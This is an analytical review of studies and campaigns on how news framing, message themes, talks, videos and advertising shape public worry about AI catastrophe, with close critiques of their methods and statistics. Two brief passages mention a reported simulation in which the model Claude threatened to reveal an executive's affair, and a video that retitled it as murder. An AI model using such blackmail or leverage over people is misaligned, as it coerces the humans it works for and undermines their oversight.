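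The catastrophe articles probably increased worry about losing control, compared with neutral ones. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, which hides the difference. But the comparison between groups also has problems, because the comprehension test removed 3 of the 100 catastrophe readers but 38 of the 200 people in one of the other groups. Articles about film and shopping suggestions may also have made AI seem less threatening than usual. Compared only with people who read about language models, the catastrophe readers scored about 0.2 points higher.

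The verbs may have mattered so little because readers already had their own ways of thinking about chatbots. Eighty-nine percent of the participants had used one, and somebody who chats with a machine every week may think of it as a sort of person whatever journalists write. Fear might even influence the language people use about AI. Participants described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading, and those who had read about catastrophe used more human-like phrases afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this increase strong, but their Bayes factor of 2.7 is inconclusive by their own standard, and the second picture was different from the first.

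A German experiment did find an effect of wording. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 people a news article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Some versions emphasised the benefits and others the risks. Some described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, others as precise and objective. People trusted AI more when the article emphasised benefits, and more still when it described the chatbot as precise and objective.

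This only partly conflicts with the American result. Describing a chatbot as "empathetic" rather than "precise" changes the claim about what it is good at, whereas Hou and colleagues tried to change the language without changing the claims. Trust in AI as a source of scientific information is also very different from fear of extinction. A chatbot's capability might lead someone both to trust its medical answers and to fear its successors.

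Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude people who gave the same answer to every question in more than one block. That rule would have removed 73.5 percent of the respondents, so they relaxed it to five or more blocks before analysing any data. Many participants in online studies like this are probably not reading very closely, which would make the effects of subtle differences in wording harder to detect.

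### Choosing a theme

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages about AI risk to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and people picked the most and the least compelling.

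In maximum difference scaling, also called best-worst scaling, people pick the best and worst messages from a set. This forces them to choose, whereas many people who rate messages one at a time give high marks to nearly all of them. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best.

Here is an invented example, in which 100 people see the same four messages once:

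| Message about | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| Extinction | 20 | 45 | −25 |
| Biased software | 10 | 35 | −25 |

The scores always add up to zero because every "best" comes with a "worst", so they show only how the messages compare with each other. They could have been the same if all four messages had terrified people or if none had interested anybody. Extinction and biased software have equal scores, although twice as many people picked extinction as the best message. A campaign looking for a few committed volunteers might reasonably prefer the extinction message.

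In the real survey, messages about jobs performed best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. The abstract states that existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Each theme had only three messages, so a single message could shift its average considerably. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real, scored so badly that without it the theme's average would have been about zero. The extinction theme might also have scored better with different messages, but it would have needed a large improvement to match the jobs theme.

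The more important limit is that participants said which messages they found compelling, not what they believed about the risk. People can find a message compelling without changing their estimate of a risk. In AI Impacts' first poll, many of the people who lowered their estimates of the danger had called the argument they read fairly compelling. Messages that people find less compelling can also change beliefs. Existential risk ranked last in Trippenbach and colleagues' study, but headlines about it made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

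The survey also did not record whether anyone signed a petition. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. A theme can therefore do best in the survey and still lead few people to write to politicians.

The researchers had a practical interest in the answer. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and the others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take existential risk seriously, but they plan to talk about jobs and children to win support for measures such as independent audits and compulsory safety testing. They hope these measures will reduce the risk of catastrophe too. They admit that the plan could lead to nothing more than parental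 controls for chatbots, or that opponents could dismiss it as a moral panic.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the failure of extinction messages mainly to fear of death. According to terror management theory, people reminded that they will die defend themselves by dismissing the reminder and holding on to what they already believe. The researchers add that people underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of this applies to AI.

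Their own results fit the death explanation poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people in huge numbers, did better than messages about inequality. The children's theme came second, and focus group participants kept bringing up two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots. Personal relevance seems a better explanation. Another, simpler explanation is that many people thought extinction was unlikely or thought a petition would not prevent it.

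These reactions may have changed since. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk, but the polls of September 2026 have made that statement out of date. Repeating the survey with the same 18 messages would show whether existential risk still comes last.

### One victim or many

Charities have long known that a story about one hungry child can raise more money than a statistic about millions. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a test of this idea for AI, which Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one with figures for the scale of the problem.

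Every story increased concern, and the stories with a single victim increased it more. According to the text of the post, participants also found those stories more vivid, but according to the note under its chart, they found them less vivid.

The statistics suggest that the note contains a mistake. The researchers coded single-victim stories as 1 and statistical stories as 2, so a negative effect means that statistical stories produced less concern. The total effect was −0.06, and the part that ran through vividness was −0.04. If statistical stories had been more vivid, and vividness raises concern, the effect through vividness would have been positive.

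The effect is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016), but it is very small. If the concern scale ran from 1 to 5, 0.06 points would be 1.5 percent of its range, and less on a longer scale. All the stories raised concern, so the choice of victim probably mattered much less than reading about a harm at all. The post's conclusion that vividness fully explains the difference is also too strong. The researchers assigned the stories at random but could not assign how vivid people found them, and some other quality of the stories may have made them both more vivid and more worrying.

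This technique is hard to apply to existential risk, which has no victims yet. However, the most compelling story in the study was about a future victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, and it was the only one not taken from a real news report. So a story can work even if its events have not happened, although chemical weapons may just be more frightening than biased software, whoever the victim is.

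In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had some participants spend several minutes writing a story about their own lives after a policy failure, with an AI system suggesting the next few words. The topics were cuts to science funding, which in the story delayed a specialist appointment by 14 months, and a cyberattack on satellites. Other participants read an expert's story on the same topic, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

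Writing about themselves made people feel that the risk was closer to their own lives than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations on one subject and 0.38 on the other. The effect on policy opinions differed more between the subjects. Compared with the expert's story, support for satellite protection rose by 0.54 standard deviations. Support for science funding rose by only 0.16, and did not clearly differ from support among people who had written about something unrelated. Part of this difference may come from how Ashkinaze and colleagues measured opinions, with two questions about science funding and seven about satellites.

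In the science funding experiment, opinions changed mainly among people who knew little about the subject. If the same holds for AI, a personal story about catastrophe would probably have had more effect in 2022 than it would now, when most people have heard the basic idea many times.

Pictures seem to matter even less than stories. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a nationally representative survey experiment, people who read a "social progress" description of AI supported it more than people who read a "Pandora's box" description. Adding pictures made no difference, whether they showed virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. This is some evidence against the belief that Terminator photographs in newspapers frighten the public. It does not rule out an effect from the films themselves, which expose viewers to such images for two hours and which many participants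 had presumably seen.

Vivid stories can also mislead people about how common a harm is, an effect these studies did not measure. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. Trippenbach and colleagues say that Adam Raine's death may lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are. They recommend stories like his anyway, because they want to make the issue more salient. A campaign that did this could leave people more worried and less accurate. A vivid story in which a doctor's AI assistant saves a child could distort beliefs just as badly in the other direction.

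### Messengers and expert agreement

Warnings about AI have come from scientists, company heads, campaigners and a pope. Researchers could test which of them people believe by giving everyone the same warning and randomly varying the named source, but no published experiment seems to have done this for existential risk.

The closest experiment is *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Participants read the same argument about a policy, such as making social media platforms liable for what users post. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The AI label did not make the argument less persuasive. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, so that any difference between the labels would be easy to detect.

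The comparison leaves out the messenger's motive and party, so it may understate how much messengers matter. The head of an AI company who warns about AI has a more obvious stake in the subject than an AI model has in platform liability, and about a quarter of Politico's respondents took such warnings for marketing. People may well react more strongly to a politician they dislike than to an unfamiliar expert.

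Campaigners on other scientific issues often tell people how many experts agree. According to the gateway belief model, people first correct their idea of what experts think, then adjust their own beliefs and feelings, and finally change which policies they support. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two preregistered experiments that applied the model to AI. People who read that scientists agreed became more convinced of the agreement, which was associated with more favourable beliefs, more hope and more support for AI research.

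These messages were about AI doing good, so the experiments don't show that a statement of agreement about danger would raise fear. The effects on support were also indirect. An experiment can show that the message changed how much agreement people perceived, but the later steps, from perceived agreement to beliefs, hope and support, are only correlations. An indirect effect can also look convincing even when the message's overall effect on support is small.

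A campaign about existential risk would have a more basic difficulty, because experts disagree about the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, starts from a "massive divergence" in their views. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.) It found that many of them, though skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Sceptics could fairly reply that people who know these ideas well learned them partly because they were already worried.

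An honest message could still report that many leading experts consider the risk a priority, as the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement did in 2023. It could also report a survey figure, but the same figure can be worded in different ways. If the median expert put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, a campaigner could truthfully write that half of experts think the chance is 5 percent or more, and a critic could truthfully write that half think it is 5 percent or less. Nobody seems to have tested how differently readers respond to the two wordings, and the experiment would be cheap to run.

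### Does content matter more than wording?

Hou and colleagues' results suggest that a message's content matters more than its wording, since their articles about catastrophe changed opinions and their use of human-like verbs hardly did. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly found that messages on jobs and children did better than those on other themes, whichever rhetorical tactic they used. Other experiments that found clear effects also changed the information people received. For example, in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that positive messages about AI's environmental impact made Americans more optimistic about that impact and less supportive of regulation.

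The comparison between content and wording has not been fair, though. The catastrophe articles differed from the neutral ones in almost everything, including facts, sources and tone, while the human-like versions differed from the others only in some phrases. Hou and colleagues also did not edit the language of the catastrophe articles, so any human-like verbs in them may have contributed to the effect. Wording can clearly matter elsewhere, such as in a poll question, where replacing "will" with "could potentially" can change what a worried answer means.

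Professional communicators mostly give advice on tone and claims together. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI for the public good. This changes a message's claim as well as its tone, because harm that designers can prevent is not inevitable. According to the institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the researchers tried out metaphors first and then descriptions of particular issues. They were looking for frames that open up new ways of thinking about AI, which is a different goal from making people's estimates of a risk more accurate.

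A cleaner experiment would use two articles, one about catastrophe and one about everyday uses, each in a version with human-like verbs and a version with plain ones. Researchers could see whether human-like verbs do more harm when the subject is already frightening. I don't expect a large difference.

The catastrophe group read about an Anthropic study in which the AI model Claude, in a simulation, threatened to reveal an executive's affair. A careful journalist could replace "threatened" with "generated a threatening message," and readers would still learn about the blackmail.

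## Talks, videos and mass campaigns

People tend to give higher estimates of the risk from AI right after a talk, video or article about catastrophe. In two studies, one at Harvard and one by a campaigning nonprofit, estimates rose by an average of between six and seven percentage points, but neither study had a comparison group. Mass campaigns reach far more people, but their organisers mostly count views, sign-ups and messages to politicians. None appears to have published data on whether its audience's beliefs changed.

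### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes and then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Kestin prompted Soares to elaborate on his argument but also raised objections, such as that language models might understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI because companies train them on human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

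Kestin and Soares asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended. The first survey had 129 respondents and the second had 113, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

Among those 89, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent.

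Kestin and Soares also report that the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, a much bigger change than in the average, but the average gives a better idea of how much opinion changed. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, and the researchers treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median is the middle person's answer, so it could not rise by less than 20 points, and a few people switching to the next range can be enough to cause that rise.

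People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so after the event the people who knew least tended to think catastrophe most likely. Supporters of AI literacy could argue that knowledge protects people from a persuasive speaker. Campaigners could reply that well-informed people had already taken the arguments into account and heard nothing new, which would also fit the results. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who were surprised by much of the talk may have rated their prior knowledge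 lower.

The ten self-described experts are too few to support any conclusion. Even if each had been as likely to move up as the people who knew "a great deal", there would have been about an 8 percent chance (0.78¹⁰) that none of them did.

Confidence also rose, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 among people with little familiarity. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people genuinely updated their beliefs. But an hour with one speaker could also make people more certain of something false, and the survey had no factual questions to test whether they had learned anything.

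The rise in the estimates is unlikely to be random, as 29 went up and only six went down. Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times as likely under their best-fitting hypothesis as they would be if people who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down. They chose the best-fitting hypothesis after seeing the data, so it was bound to fit at least as well as the alternative, but a split this uneven would still be very unlikely by chance.

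That calculation does not show why people changed their answers. They answered the same questions again after an hour of hearing that AI might kill everyone. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt social pressure to give a higher figure, although the survey was anonymous. One of the two researchers was the speaker, who had a book and a cause to promote, and the other had led the conversation.

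The Harvard audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their average estimate was already above 50 percent. AI researchers answering a similar question in a 2023 survey gave an average of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent, although that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. Forty audience members answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who answered both. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would be about 4.4 points.

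A comparison group can be inexpensive. When a talk has more applicants than seats, the organisers can allocate the seats by lottery and send the same two surveys to the people who miss out.

### Articles and videos

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, studied people who had not chosen to attend an event. *Paper Summary*, a post about her research, describes ten online surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. The material included a video of Elon Musk, a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings, and articles from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. On average, participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century at 13.5 percent before seeing the material and 20.3 percent afterwards.

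This rise of 6.8 points is close to Harvard's 6.4, although the Harvard audience's initial estimate was almost four times as high and they listened for an hour. A short video may be as persuasive as an hour-long event. Demand effects may also explain part of both rises, but estimates rose by only about 1.3 percent when AI Impacts asked people before and after a short written argument.

Georgiadis also asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Before seeing the material, more than 90 percent did not mention AI or robots. Afterward, an average of 40 percent added AI to their list or ranked it higher, with individual surveys ranging from 26 to 64 percent. Part of this change may be due to memory, since someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will have AI in mind.

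The scoring may make the effect look more one-sided than it was. Georgiadis counted any increase as a success and treated a decrease the same as no change. Under this scoring, one person in five in AI Impacts' poll would have counted as persuaded by the arguments, even though many others lowered their estimates.

On average, videos raised awareness 4.8 points more than articles did. But the videos featured Musk and Hawking, so the speakers' fame might explain the difference. A fair comparison of the formats would give people the same words from the same person, either on video or in print. Georgiadis did not check how long the effects lasted.

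One reader of the post objected to measuring the success of outreach by how many people have "a new nightmare". The reply was that people can handle their emotions and have a right to know.

### Asking people whether they changed

In the pilot study for *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson recruited 80 people through Prolific, for $125.71 in total, and another 20 from his friends and family. Each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk and then said how it had affected their concern. Wilson did not ask any questions before they read the texts. Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned, including 21 percent who said they were much more concerned. About 80 percent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

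Wilson also reports a "moderate" effect on concern, based on a Cohen's f of 0.228. However, this statistic measures how much the results differed between the four texts, and it would be zero even if all four had raised concern by the same large amount. The differences were also not statistically significant, so the figure is no evidence that reading the texts changed anyone's mind.

People are poor judges of how much their own opinions have changed. Graham and Coppock (2021) found in *Asking About Attitude Change* that when pollsters ask whether some information made people more or less supportive of something, many instead state how supportive they are. Graham and Coppock call this response substitution. A person who already feared AI might say an article made her "more concerned" simply because she is concerned.

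Graham and Coppock ran an experiment about Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican politician whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Some participants read about the accusation and said whether it made them less likely to support him. Eighty-seven percent of Democrats said it did, while most Republicans said it made no difference. Other participants were randomly assigned to read about Cornish with or without the accusation, and then rated their support on a seven-point scale. Contrary to the first group's self-reports, the accusation reduced support among Republicans by two points but made almost no difference among Democrats (0.02 points), presumably because few of them would have voted for him anyway.

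Graham and Coppock recommend asking people what their opinion is now, and then what it would have been if they had not known the information. In the Cornish experiment, this produced estimates of −0.49 points for Democrats and −1.07 for Republicans. These were still wrong, but they correctly showed a larger effect among Republicans. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* reports a similar comparison after a new COVID variant emerged. When researchers asked directly about change, 39 percent of people said they were more concerned. With the two-part question, the figure was 17 percent.

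Cutting Wilson's 79 percent by the same proportion would be wrong, because the subject and the people were different. But he could have avoided the problem by asking a random half of his 100 participants how concerned they were before they read anything, and the other half after they had finished. Nobody would then have had to judge how much their concern had changed or answer the same question twice.

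### Warnings on YouTube

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, has put much of its public effort into online video. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the videos on its own YouTube channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a popular creator received 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow received 1.8 million. ControlAI (2026) counts 14 such videos up to January 2026, with creators who have over 20 million subscribers between them.

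Presenters do not always believe these messages. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes several points of view seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Viewers who know this from his other videos might discount the warning, or might find it more credible because he isn't a campaigner, but no one appears to have asked them.

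Competition for views also affects what the videos say. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about the Anthropic experiment in which an AI model resorted to blackmail. The video flopped at first, but it reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. This supports Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' complaint that frightening stories attract larger audiences.

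Other organisations are paying for similar work. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects, and its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required experienced creators to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, including jobs as well as catastrophe.

Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch tried to work out what donors get for this money, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025). They found that a single video by the channel AI in Context had cost about $126,000, including staff time, and that the animation channel Rational Animations had spent about $4.4 million in all. They then estimated how many minutes people had spent watching each channel and adjusted the total:

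adjusted minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × A × F × M) / cost

A is how influential the audience is, F is how well the video conveys its message, and M is how closely that message matches the funder's values, on a scale from −1 to 1. Good channels produced between 150 and 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. YouTube advertisements or a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement would each produce about eight unadjusted minutes per dollar.

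These scores depend heavily on the estimates behind them. One creator replied that his score would be 389 instead of 18 if Chen and Abramovitch used his own figures for viewing time and costs, but they disputed his costs. He also doubted their assumption that viewers watch a third of a typical video, because people watch only about 12 percent of his most popular podcasts.

A more basic limit is that no term in the formula measures belief. Abramovitch judged how well each video conveyed its message by watching it himself, without questioning other viewers. A video could score highly even if it convinced no one. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply on the same forum, argues for further criteria.

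### What ControlAI counts

ControlAI wants to expand from online videos to national advertising. In Miotti, Amadori and Alfour's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence), its leaders estimate that people in the United States have seen its messages about 200 million times. With $16 million a year for advertisements, they hope to reach about 2 billion views. Their more cautious estimate is 800 million, enough to reach every American adult three times or a tenth of adults 30 times each. They prefer to repeat the message to fewer people, because a marketing rule of thumb holds that people need to see a message seven to ten times to remember it.

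The organisation deliberately chooses numerical goals. It has 180,000 email subscribers, and about 2 percent of them act when it emails a request, which would be about 3,600 people each time. More than 30,000 people have used its website to send over 200,000 messages to politicians. That averages almost seven messages per person, so the number of messages makes participation look larger than it was. An American who writes once to both senators and a representative sends three messages.

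Miotti and colleagues argue that clear targets keep staff from fooling themselves about their progress. They also write that vague dislike of AI is not enough, and can even be harmful, because only people who specifically fear extinction will support a ban on superintelligence. By that standard, a video that only made a million people dislike AI companies would have failed, even though its view count would look the same as a successful video's.

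Emails from the public also seem to have less effect on politicians than personal meetings. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers persuaded between five and ten parliamentarians to support the campaign's statement, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. ControlAI says about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support the statement. However, those who agree to a briefing are probably more sympathetic to begin with, and signing a statement does not show what a politician believes about the risk.

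### Films, books and cinema advertisements

The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about superhuman AI, had 5.8 million YouTube views when The Philadelphia Inquirer published its article. Researchers surveyed audiences before and after *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, but no one seems to have published a comparable study of *The AI Doc*. The Harvard survey is the only known measurement of how the launch of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* affected an audience. Sales do not measure that effect, since many people who buy a book with that title presumably agree with it already.

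In November 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute launched an advertising campaign with outdoor advertisements in New York and a video that it planned to show in cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) praises the investment but doubts that the video will persuade anyone new to the subject, because it does not define superintelligence or explain why superintelligence would be dangerous. The video makes viewers feel that extinction would be terrible, which nearly everyone already thinks. In survey terms, it addresses perceived severity but not perceived likelihood. Another user replied that the video seemed fine because plenty of people distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone.

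A survey could test which of them is right. If the reply is correct, people who had already heard the argument should change more after the video than people who had not. That would be the opposite of the pattern at Harvard, where the speaker had time to explain himself.

### Advertising in favour of AI

The AI industry and its allies have far more money for persuasion, though much of it goes to election campaigns. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started with more than $100 million and spent $10 million on a campaign for a national AI law that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). A former aide to President Trump planned to spend another $100 million promoting the administration's AI agenda,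 according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026).

Build American AI, the fund's advocacy arm, is the easiest part of this effort to compare with ControlAI. Transformer found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up as supporters. By early March 2026, people had viewed the advertisements 10 to 12 million times, and the group claimed more than 500,000 supporters. If nearly all of them came from the advertisements, each supporter cost roughly a dollar, and about one person signed up for every 20 to 24 views.

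ControlAI has one subscriber for roughly every 1,100 times its messages appeared. The 50-fold difference between this rate and Build American AI's doesn't show how much more popular the industry's message is, because Build American AI designed these advertisements to collect contact details, ControlAI's total includes all its material, and platforms count views in different ways. Some of Build American AI's supporters may also have misunderstood what they were joining. In one advertisement, the group wrote that "Congress must act now", which someone in favour of strict regulation could endorse, but in its template letter to politicians it asked them to remove unnecessary rules.

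The advertisements asked people to help the United States "beat China" and keep jobs at home, and did not try to calm fears of superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises reporting by WIRED that the group also paid social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's. Campaigners on both sides were therefore trying to make people worry. A person could accept the warning about China and still think AI might destroy humanity, so even a very successful campaign of this kind might have no effect on doom narratives.

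The election advertisements often had even less to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates. One praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The journalist Sledge describes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) how the funds changed tactics when they faced a backlash from both parties.

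Most of the Republicans the AI funds supported lost in November 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A rival group called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. But elections depend on many things besides AI. If an advertisement praises a candidate's loyalty to Trump, the election result will not show whether the advertisement changed what voters think about AI.

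### Where measurement stops

Campaigners hope that people will see a message, pay attention, change their beliefs, come to treat the issue as important and finally do something about it. Measurement is thinnest in the middle of this chain:

| Step | What a researcher could measure | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Views | How often a message appeared | 1.8 million for the SciShow episode |
| Attention | Minutes watched, or what people remember | Chen and Abramovitch's estimates of viewing time |
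| Belief | Estimates of the risk, with a comparison group | No known figure for a mass campaign |
| Salience | Whether people name AI when asked about the country's main problems | No known figure for a mass campaign |
| Action | Messages to politicians, donations or votes | More than 30,000 people who wrote through ControlAI's website |

The gap matters because people can act without having changed their minds. ControlAI's 30,000 letter-writers might have started worrying about extinction when they saw a video, or they might have worried for years and only needed a form to fill in. Finding people who already agree helps a campaign, but it does not change public risk perception.

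An invented example shows how much depends on the missing figures. Suppose a million different people watch a video, and 5 percent of them think catastrophe is more likely the next day. If a third of the effect lasts for a month, about 17,000 people still hold the new belief. If one in ten of those now treats AI as a major issue, about 1,700 people might vote on it because of the video. If only half a percent had changed their minds at first, the same million views would have produced about 170 such people.

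Campaigners sometimes answer that polls show the effect. Negative opinion of AI did increase in 2026, when warnings were more prominent, but the industry also advertised heavily that year. Anyone who credits the warnings with the change should explain why the industry's far larger budget did not prevent it.

### Assigning regions by lottery

The most direct way to measure a campaign's effect is to choose at random where it runs. A campaigner could take 40 similar media markets (areas that receive the same local television stations), group them into 20 pairs by size and political leaning, and toss a coin to choose which market in each pair gets the advertisements. An independent pollster would survey people in all 40 markets before the campaign, just after it and two months later, without mentioning the sponsor.

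This design avoids most of the problems of the Harvard survey. Respondents would have no reason to connect the questions with an advertisement they saw last week, so demand effects should be small. National news would reach both groups equally. The pollster could ask about jobs and privacy as well as extinction, to learn whether the campaign had raised a specific fear or a general dislike of AI. A few factual questions would help show whether people had become better informed.

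The main difficulty is the sample size required. If 30 percent of people notice the advertisements, and concern about extinction rises by five percentage points among them, the rise across the whole region is only 1.5 points. If about half the population is concerned initially, the pollster would need roughly 17,400 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. Interviewing the same people before and after could halve that number if their first answers predict their second ones fairly well.

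Even that is optimistic, because people in the same place share employers, politicians and local news, so their answers tend to change together. A factory closure in one region could look like an effect of the campaign. Researchers therefore need many regions as well as many respondents. Online videos also spread beyond the places where a campaigner pays to show them, which would make the two groups more alike and the campaign's effect look smaller than it was.

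Campaigners already choose where to advertise, so they could run such a test with little change to their plans. Miotti and colleagues suggest concentrating on a few carefully selected American states. According to Axios, Build American AI's campaign for data centres is aimed at battleground states. When organisers pick places because opinion there is contested or about to shift, later changes are hard to attribute to the advertisements. If they chose the order at random instead, every region could still receive the campaign eventually, and those still waiting would serve as the comparison group.

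### Surveys that an event interrupts

Researchers cannot randomly assign who is exposed to an accident or a surprise resignation, so they have to compare answers from just before and just after the event in a survey that was already under way. The event has to be unexpected, because if newspapers have discussed it for weeks, some of the people interviewed "before" will already have reacted.

Political scientists used this approach in May 2024, when a New York jury convicted Donald Trump while a large survey was under way. Among people who had supported him in an earlier round, those interviewed after the verdict were about as likely to support him as those interviewed before it. Yet when asked directly, most of his supporters said the conviction had made them more likely to vote for him. Relying on the direct question would have meant reporting a large effect where there was hardly any.

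A pollster might interview 1,000 people a day about several national issues, including AI. If a prominent scientist unexpectedly resigned on a Wednesday and warned of an AI catastrophe, the margin of error on the change in answers from Tuesday to Thursday would be about 4.4 points. Combining the seven days before and the seven days after would reduce it to about 1.7 points, but other news would have more time to affect the answers.

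Researchers can check whether the two groups are comparable. If concern about housing costs jumped on the same day as concern about AI, the pollster had probably reached different kinds of people, or something else had happened. Researchers can also compare the days before and after arbitrary dates with no important news. If they often find differences as large as the one after the resignation, the resignation was probably not the cause.

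This design measures the effect of everything that followed the event, including the warning, rebuttals and jokes. After a real accident, it also could not separate the effect of campaigners' warnings from the effect of the accident. A campaign could avoid that problem by choosing its launch date at random and telling only the pollster.

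## Whether learning about AI changes worry about it

People who know more about AI tend to be slightly less afraid of it, although some kinds of knowledge are associated with more fear. These correlations don't show whether taking a course would change how afraid someone is. Researchers who have run trials of AI lessons mostly measured how people used chatbots afterwards, not how much they worried.

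### Knowledge, enthusiasm and fear

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, gave people multiple-choice tests about AI and asked how willing they were to use it. People with lower scores were generally more willing. Most people expect the opposite. All 36 executives the researchers questioned at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy. Tully and colleagues think people who know less are more willing to use AI because it seems more magical to them. For example, someone who doesn't know how a program could write a love poem may feel awe when it does.

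These people were keener even though they saw more danger. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower scores were more afraid that AI would make us lose our humanity, turn against humans, make humans obsolete or stop people connecting with each other. On average, each extra correct answer on a 17-question test went with 0.09 points less fear on a seven-point scale, so five more correct answers went with about half a point less. The published statistics imply that test scores accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in fear. Tully and colleagues also averaged the four fears, one of which, losing human connection, has little to do with existential risk.

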